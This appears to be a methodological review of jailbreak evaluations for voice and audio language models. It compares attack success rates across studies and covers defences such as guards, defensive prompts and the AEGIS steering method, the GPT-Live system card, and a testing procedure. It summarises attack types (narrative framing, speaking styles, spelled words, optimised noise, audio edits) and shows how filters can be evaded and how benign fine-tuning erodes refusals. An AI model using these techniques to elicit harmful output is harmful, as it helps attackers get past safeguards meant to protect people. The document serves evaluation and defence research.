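With VoiceShield in place, the literal jailbreak's success rate fell from 17.6% to 0.4%, below the 4.4% for the plain request. Instructions that make the model more likely to comply apparently also make the attack easier for the guard to detect. Narrative framing's success rate fell by more than half, to below those of the audio edits. The rates for content dilution and the speaking styles hardly changed.

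Feng and colleagues conclude that the guard performs poorly when an attacker searches through many ways of speaking. This result is partly due to the test's design, in which the guard fails if it misses even one recording that would work. Most of the varied recordings are also translations, so the guard may be weak on other languages rather than on unusual voices.

The order changed again with the defensive prompt. Four of the five attacks had success rates between 7.3% and 9.8%, too close to rank, and the audio edits fell to 2.2%. Speaking styles remained nominally first, a tenth of a percentage point ahead of narrative framing. Their lead was eight points without a defence and 28 under VoiceShield.

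The averages also hide cases where the defensive prompt, an instruction to refuse, made an attack more successful. It raised the success rate of the speaking styles from 12% to 22% on MOSS-Audio-4B, and that of content dilution from 39% to 50% on Voxtral Small. A test on a single model could easily have produced one of these results.

Differences of one or two points between these results on one model may be noise and shouldn't decide a ranking. VoiceShield can only replace an answer with a refusal, so it should never raise a success rate. Yet for several combinations of model and attack, the rate is one or two points higher with the guard than without it. On Phi-4-multimodal, for example, the success rate of the audio edits rose from 13% to 15%.

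Both defences also made the models refuse more harmless requests. The refusal rate for these requests rose from 17.1% to 30.7% with VoiceShield and to 46.1% with the defensive prompt. VoiceShield reduced successful attacks by 21.4 points for narrative framing but only 1.7 points for the speaking styles, so the 13.6-point increase in unnecessary refusals was a poor trade-off against the speaking styles.

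### Headline rates side by side

Results from different studies are rarely comparable enough to rank attacks, even when the test conditions look alike. In Yu and colleagues' study, the black-box AdvWave with a standard voice had a success rate of 89.61% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first version of *JALMBench* used the same attack, number of rounds and judge on a model of the same name, and its published average implies a rate of 100%. Both took their requests from AdvBench, though one used only 50. A ten-point gap between two attacks in separate papers is therefore not enough to rank them, since the same attack differed by about ten points between these two similar tests.

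Rates from different studies in the table below cannot be compared directly. For each headline figure, the last column gives a comparable rate from the same study, measured with the same number of attempts or rounds. "None" means that the study has no such control for that figure. The table leaves out Chen and colleagues' results, which are mean scores, and the overall rate for SACRED-Bench, which mixes jailbreaks with a different task.

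| Study and attack | Headline rate | Model | Requests | Attempts | Judge | Access | Comparable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Qu and colleagues, spoken question | 69.14% | Four open models | 350 questions | Any of 5 | Llama Guard 3 | Black-box, speech and text | 51.67%, typed question with instruction |
| Yang, Qu and colleagues, spelled word | 70.67% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 from AdvBench | Any of 5 | Llama Guard 3 | Black-box, speech and text | 62.67%, word spoken normally |
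| Shen and colleagues, story | 77.8% | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, May 2024 | 30 questions | Average of three stories | Two researchers | Black-box, speech only | 23.3%, plain spoken question |
| Hughes and colleagues, random edits | 71% | GPT-4o Realtime | 159 from HarmBench | Any of 7,200 | Automated, checked by hand | Black-box | None at 7,200 attempts |
| Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, accent with reverberation | 61.25% | MERaLiON | AdvBench | 1 | Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | 4.00%, same accent without reverberation |
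| Djanibekov and colleagues, optimised noise | 91.69% | LLaMA-Omni | 246 questions | Repeated optimisation | Match with target reply | White-box | None; random noise (0.0%) had no optimisation |
| Yu and colleagues, AdvWave with expressive voices | 98.26% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | AdvBench | 30 rounds | GPT-4o | Black-box | 89.61%, standard voice |
| Qian and Li, altered delivery | 46.3% | Qwen2-Audio | 95 from AdvBench and HarmBench | Any of 6 | Two of three automated judges | Black-box, speech only | None at six attempts |
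| *DuplexJail*, interruption | 40.3% | PersonaPlex | AdvBench | 1, averaged over three runs | Same judge for every delay | Black-box | 31.2%, same prompt after the answer |
| *JALMBench*, AdvWave | 96.2% | 12 models | 246 requests | 30 rounds | GPT-4o | Black-box | None at 30 rounds |
| Feng and colleagues, speaking styles | 45.8% | Ten open models | 100 from JailbreakBench | Any of 20 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Black-box, speech only | 22.3%, audio edits |
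| Feng and colleagues, narrative framing | 37.6% | Ten open models | 100 from JailbreakBench | 1 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Black-box, speech only | 7.1%, plain spoken request |

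## Comparing models that have different safeguards

In a 2024 study by Yang, Qu and colleagues, four open voice models gave harmful answers to an average of 69.14% of plain spoken questions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for 1.81%. Under a jailbreak, Gemini's rate was 70.67%. The study is known for the similar rates of 69.14% and 70.67%, but they are not a fair comparison of the models' safety because only the second was measured with a jailbreak.

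| | 350 plain spoken questions | 50 questions with a word spelled aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Four open models, average | 69.14% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.81% | 70.67% |

These are all any-of-five rates. The models can be compared only within a column, and only the plain-question column has figures for all of them. In that column, the open models' rate is about 38 times Gemini's. Gemini's 70.67% shows that an attack could get past its protections, but not whether the open models would have resisted that attack better. *JALMBench* later tried the spelling attack on open models, using different requests and one attempt per request, and success rates ranged from 2% on SpeechGPT to 88% on SALMONN.

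The two headline rates are similar, but the per-attempt rates are further apart, at 51.4% for the open models and 43.20% for Gemini.

In the study, the researchers ran the open models on their own graphics cards with no outside protection, but reached Gemini through Google's API, which had a safety filter. They attribute Gemini's low rate partly to the filter. They suggest that training Gemini on several kinds of input from the start may also have helped, though they could not verify this. The 1.81% rate therefore applies to Gemini and its filter together.

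### The model, the API and the product

One model name can refer to three things. The bare model is the set of parameters, run without external safeguards. The API version comes with the developer's filters, at the customer's chosen setting, and any instructions the customer has written. The consumer product adds an app, the developer's own instructions, account monitoring and sometimes other models.

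A model can rank differently depending on whether an evaluator tests it with or without its safeguards. Suppose that, without safeguards, model A complies with 30% of plain harmful requests and model B with 10%. A's developer then adds a filter that stops 90% of its harmful answers, while B still has no filter. A's rate falls to 3%, so A looks safer than B. If an attack hides the harmful words from the filter without changing how the models respond, A's rate returns to 30% and B's stays at 10%.

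All of these rates can be correct. A company choosing between the two services needs the rates measured with the filter on, both for plain requests and under attack, while one that plans to download A and run it without the filter needs the 30% rate.

### Why the same model can have different rates

An API may return an error or an empty answer when its filter blocks a request. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 requests, the filter blocks 40, and the judge finds 12 harmful answers among the other 60. The attack success rate for the whole system, including the filter, is 12%. Dropping the blocked requests gives 20%, which is no longer the system's rate. It isn't a reliable rate for the model alone either, because the filter probably removed the most blatant requests. Without the filter, the model might have given harmful answers to none of the blocked requests or all of them, so its own rate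 could be anywhere from 12% to 52%.

Evaluators should repeat calls that time out or lose their connection, because counting them as refusals would make an unreliable service look safe.

Filter settings matter because some APIs let customers change them. Different settings may partly explain why two studies mentioned earlier recorded success rates of 0% and 57.96% for typed requests on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Readers can check this only if evaluators report the settings they used.

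A hosted model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier voice models come from the latest versions of those models, so they may differ from the figures it published at launch. Its list of safety reports, *Deployment safety*, includes October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which kept their names.

Such an update can affect a voice product even if the voice model stays the same. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that GPT‑Live‑1 can hand reasoning and tool use to a second model. The developer chooses that model, which may be Luna, GPT‑6 Astra (which is more capable than Luna) or another company's model. Two phone agents built on GPT‑Live‑1 can therefore have different success rates on the same requests.

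OpenAI calls the second model a "backend text model", so in the API this part of the system presumably behaves as a cascade. An evaluator who finds that emotion has no effect should check which of the two models produced the answers, though an angry delivery could still affect whether GPT‑Live‑1 passes a request to the backend model.

The paid and free versions of ChatGPT also differed at launch. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a DeepLearning.AI article written before the API release, reports that GPT‑Live‑1 mini, the default voice model for free users, could call only GPT‑5.5 Instant. It also reports that GPT‑Live‑1 at its high reasoning setting scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 45.3% for the previous voice system. If these two systems complied with the same share of harmful technical requests, their success rates would be equal even though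 the more capable one would probably give more useful answers.

Poor comprehension has the opposite effect, because it can make a model that rarely refuses look safe. SALMONN-7B was built on the text model Vicuna-7B. When Yang, Qu and colleagues typed their harmful questions, Vicuna gave a harmful answer to 68.19% of them at least once in five attempts, while SALMONN did so for 32.76%. They attribute the lower rate to irrelevant answers. In their spoken tests, SALMONN's safe and harmful answers mostly began with the same words, which suggests that the safe answers were also attempts to answer the question, not refusals.

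If a model understands a share *c* of the harmful requests and complies with a share *r* of those, then

success rate = *c* × *r*

A model that understands 40% of harmful spoken requests and complies with half of those has a success rate of 20%. A model that understands 95% and complies with a quarter of those has a rate of about 24%. The second model looks slightly more dangerous, although it complies half as often when it understands the request. Testing each model with harmless requests on similar topics, in the same voices, gives a rough estimate of the share of harmful requests it understands.

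### GPT-Live as a worked case

OpenAI published its system card for GPT‑Live‑1 and GPT‑Live‑1 mini on July 8, 2026. The card describes a finished product, but it reports results from several configurations, only some of which match what a ChatGPT user would encounter.

In the product, safeguards check what the user says and what the model generates during the conversation. If they detect a problem, the system can steer the answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI also describes monitors that can degrade the service after repeated abuse, and action against individual accounts.

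These safeguards complicate the counting. If the system ends a call on the third of 20 planned attempts, the evaluator can either start a new call, which measures what a persistent attacker can achieve, or record the other 17 attempts as failures, which measures what one call can achieve. Degrading service or suspending an account also changes the system that later attempts face. An any-of-20 rate from one account may therefore be well below the chance that at least one of 20 people succeeds when each tries once.

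OpenAI ran two audio tests comparing the new models with the ones behind Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's previous voice feature. One test used prompts from recordings that users had agreed to share. For the other, OpenAI generated text prompts from its safety policies, aimed at difficult cases, and converted them to speech. The table gives scores for the full-size models. Unlike attack success rates, higher scores are safer.

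| Category | Real recordings, Advanced Voice Mode | Real recordings, GPT‑Live‑1 | Synthetic prompts, Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic prompts, GPT‑Live‑1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
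| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | not reported | not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not reported | not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

Illicit behaviour is the category closest to the harmful requests in most jailbreak studies, and GPT‑Live‑1 improved a good deal on it in both tests. The mini model improved by the same amount on synthetic prompts and by more on real recordings, from 0.60 to 0.94.

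However, the choice of prompts favours the new models, because OpenAI built each category of the real-recording test around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode had not responded ideally. Suppose two models each fail on 50 of 1,000 prompts, including ten that both fail. They are equally safe on the full set, but on a test made only from the older model's 50 failures, the older model would score 0 and the newer one 0.80.

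OpenAI can't have selected the real recordings very strictly for failures, since Advanced Voice Mode scored between 0.74 and 0.96 on them. Advanced Voice Mode may also have improved after OpenAI collected its failures, so the size of the new model's advantage is unknown. The synthetic test has a similar problem, because it concentrates on areas where OpenAI expected its existing models to do badly. OpenAI could have avoided the bias by choosing prompts before either model had answered them, or by adding an equal number of the new model's failures.

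On emotional reliance, GPT‑Live‑1 scored higher than its predecessor on synthetic prompts (0.91 against 0.72) but lower on real recordings (0.82 against 0.88). OpenAI notes that the real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, with persistent attempts to steer the model, and that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to actual use. The same caution applies to most published jailbreak tests, which use synthetic speech and a single turn.

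OpenAI says the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 is not statistically significant, but the card doesn't give the number of prompts. If the score is the share of safe responses and the two models' responses are treated as independent, a fall of that size would be significant with about 270 or more prompts. The category probably has fewer than that, so the test could easily miss a real decline of a few percentage points.

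It is also unclear whether the model received audio or transcripts in the test that used real recordings. OpenAI says that it transcribed the recordings, generated the model's response and then evaluated it. If the model received transcripts, the test can't detect weaknesses that depend on tone, accent or noise. The model did receive the synthetic prompts as audio, but in computer-generated voices.

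These scores don't belong in a table of jailbreak success rates. A "3% success rate" derived from 0.97 wouldn't be comparable to the 45.8% for speaking styles in Feng and colleagues' study, because the requests, attacks and numbers of attempts differ. The card also doesn't report how often the model refuses benign requests.

Internal and external testers attacked OpenAI's models with the system-level safeguards switched off. They began before the models had any safety training and completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved the protections. Their tests included childlike voices, impersonation, scams and alterations to the audio. OpenAI concludes that its fixes are robust but publishes no success rates, so readers can't tell how often the testers succeeded or how much protection the system-level safeguards add.

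In the card's main tests, GPT‑Live could delegate to other models. But the card's conclusion that neither voice model could plausibly reach OpenAI's "High" risk level applies only when they operate without delegation. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI relies on the safeguards of the model that receives the delegated work. That conclusion therefore doesn't cover the whole product, or a phone agent whose developer has connected GPT‑Live‑1 to another company's model.

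### Newer versions and other developers

OpenAI replaced GPT‑Live‑1 in ChatGPT with GPT‑Live‑1.1 in October 2026. According to kv.by's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, the new version's safety results were broadly similar to its predecessor's but worse for sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence. The report gives no scores, so the size of the declines is unclear. Still, evaluators can't assume that a newer version is safer in every category. An evaluator who tested ChatGPT's voice mode from September to November could have combined results from two models under the name "GPT‑Live".

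According to kv.by, OpenAI also tested whether the models were honest about their own mistakes, without the safeguards in the public versions. GPT‑Live‑1.1 admitted problems with programming tasks more often than its predecessor, but did worse when it had no internet access.

Developers also publish capability tests, which can help show how well a model understands speech. For *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation*, Google converted the prompts of ComplexFuncBench to synthetic speech. This benchmark asks a model to make a series of dependent function calls for travel bookings. Google ran it through the Gemini Live API, while Artificial Analysis and Scale AI ran two other audio tests. A high score makes it less likely that a model avoids harmful answers only because it can't follow spoken instructions, but it doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmful requests.

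Independent tests of current products have a similar gap when they leave out harmful requests. In June 2026, Bartelds and colleagues tested whether tone of voice affected ordinary decisions by Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and three other production systems. Their results can't be used to rank those systems by resistance to jailbreaks.

### Adding a safeguard to open models

Researchers can add and remove a safeguard on an open model and measure the difference, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial product. *AEGIS*, by Liao, Chiu and colleagues, did this with six open models in September 2026.

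When jailbreaks succeeded, a simple classifier could often still tell harmful inputs from harmless ones by reading the internal states in the models' middle and later layers. Information about the harm was still present, but the estimated tendency to refuse stayed near zero.

AEGIS tries to make a model refuse when its internal state indicates a risky input. A small network reads that state at a middle layer and gives the input a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, adapters (small trained additions to the otherwise unchanged model) push the later layers towards refusal. The push grows stronger until the model meets a preset criterion for refusing.

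The researchers used parts of three benchmarks: the original recordings from AJailBench, the spelling attack and voice variations from JALMBench, and the two-person conversations from SACRED-Bench. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. When AEGIS had trained on other examples from the benchmark under test, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. When the researchers left that benchmark out of training, the rate fell to 2.6%, which is a better guide to how AEGIS would handle unfamiliar attacks.

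The table gives results for four of the models, with the tested benchmark left out of training. Each cell gives the rate without AEGIS, then with it.

| Model | AJailBench | *JALMBench* | SACRED-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7.9%, 0.1% | 16.9%, 7.5% | 17.2%, 0.0% | 10.8%, 20.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 12.6%, 0.8% | 16.7%, 0.8% | 42.5%, 0.0% | 36.8%, 42.1% |
| Ultravox v0.5 | 7.2%, 4.0% | 4.4%, 2.4% | 0.4%, 0.0% | 26.8%, 28.1% |
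| Voxtral Small | 18.9%, 10.3% | 22.8%, 13.2% | 26.4%, 0.4% | 3.2%, 12.8% |

On AJailBench, Qwen2-Audio gave more unsafe answers than Ultravox when neither model used the AEGIS safeguard, but fewer when both did. Comparing a protected Qwen2-Audio with an unprotected Ultravox would make Qwen2-Audio look safer because of a defence that either model could use.

The average also hides a weak result for Voxtral Small, which still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten AJailBench and JALMBench inputs, although AEGIS stopped almost all of the SACRED-Bench conversations. Papers that claim a safeguard works on unfamiliar attacks should therefore report the result for each model and benchmark.

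Refusals of harmless requests rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points when training included the tested benchmark and 6.9 when it didn't, an increase Liao and colleagues describe as marginal. But Voxtral Small's rate quadrupled, from 3.2% to 12.8%, and Gemma's nearly doubled. The harmless requests came from a spoken version of XSTest, a set designed to reveal excessive refusals, so the increase in everyday use may be smaller.

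The researchers also compared AEGIS with other defences on Qwen2-Audio. Transcribing the audio beforehand reduced unsafe answers to the SACRED-Bench conversations from 42.45% to 3.17%, but raised them on *JALMBench* from 16.70% to 31.09%, so testing only one of these attacks would have given a misleading picture of the defence. *SARSteer*, the steering method introduced earlier, reduced unsafe answers on all three benchmarks but raised refusals of harmless requests by 41.6 percentage points.

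AEGIS needs access to a model's internal states, so outsiders can't add it to a closed commercial model. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't test attacks designed to defeat AEGIS. An attacker who knew about the risk score could look for inputs that keep it low, and the published rates don't measure how well AEGIS would work against them.

### Fine-tuning on harmless recordings

A company that adapts an open model for its own service may unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards. Roh and colleagues examined this in their April 2026 study of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on data for a particular task. They fine-tuned models on harmless audio questions and answers.

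In the most extreme result, Kimi-Audio's success rate on spoken AdvBench requests rose from 4.62% to 87.12% after researchers trained it on the quarter of one dataset whose words were most similar to harmful requests, as measured by a language model. A company wouldn't normally select its data that way, so results from training on random samples are a better guide to ordinary practice.

The table shows AdvBench results after training on the same dataset. For the last column, the researchers chose the quarter of the data that each model's audio encoder placed closest to harmful recordings.

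| Model | Before fine-tuning | Random quarter | Random half | Random three quarters | Quarter closest to harmful recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 5.38% | 2.88% | 32.69% | 58.08% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 13.85% | 18.27% | 24.62% | 14.81% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.19% | 12.31% | 10.96% | 30.09% |

Training on random samples of this dataset raised the success rate in 15 of 18 tests across AdvBench and a second query set, SafetyBench. The size of the change was hard to predict. Kimi-Audio became slightly safer on AdvBench after training on half of the data but much less safe after training on three quarters. A company should therefore test the model it has trained rather than rely on the original model's rate or a result for a similar dataset.

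The rate also depends on the query set. Training raised Kimi-Audio's rate on AdvBench by 82.5 points, to 87.12%. The same training raised its rate on SafetyBench by only 12.1 points, from 14.16% to 26.30%. The trained model failed to refuse most of AdvBench's requests, but it did not become equally likely to answer every harmful request.

The audio encoders stayed fixed during this training, so the damage must have come from changes elsewhere in the model. Roh and colleagues found that the models still detected harmful content but stopped refusing it. *AEGIS* reports a similar gap between detection and refusal in models under attack. Both findings suggest that testing whether a model recognises a harmful request can't replace testing whether it refuses.

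In the fine-tuning study, training on the harmless recordings least similar to harmful ones reduced the success rate to almost zero, as did a second defence, adding a written safety instruction when using the model. Defensive prompts have sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in other studies, so a company that relies on such a prompt should also measure those refusals.

### A procedure for comparing systems

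1. Before testing, state whether each object is a bare model, a model behind an API or a consumer product. Record the exact version, the type of account, the filter settings, any written instructions, any fine-tuning and any second model that can answer. If the provider doesn't disclose one of these, record it as unknown.

2. Give every system the same plain requests and the same attacks, with the same number of attempts. Where access allows, run both with the safeguards on and off. Outsiders usually can't switch off a commercial product's safeguards, so they should compare it with other complete systems. An open model running behind a separate guard is a closer comparison for such a product than the open model alone.

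3. For each attempt, record whether the model refused, a filter blocked the request, a safeguard stopped the answer partway, the system ended the call, or the connection failed. Note how much harmful content the user had already heard. These records show which layer stopped the attack, though on a commercial product some of the outcomes may be impossible to tell apart.

4. Send harmless requests through the same system, in the same voices and with the same alterations. If a filter is adjustable, compare the systems at settings where they refuse similar shares of harmless requests. A success rate of 2% with 5% of harmless requests refused is a different achievement from 2% with 40% refused. Validate the judge separately on each system, since its errors may differ.

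5. Give the start and end dates of the test. Alternate between the systems instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that changes over time don't affect only one of them. Repeat some of the early requests at the end to look for an update. A small repeat may miss one: if the true success rate rose from 5% to 10%, an evaluator would need about 430 requests in each run for an 80% chance of detecting the change, treating the runs as independent. At the $0.05 a minute that OpenAI charged for GPT‑Live‑1 in September 2026, 430 half-minute calls would cost about $11, plus the cost of any second model.
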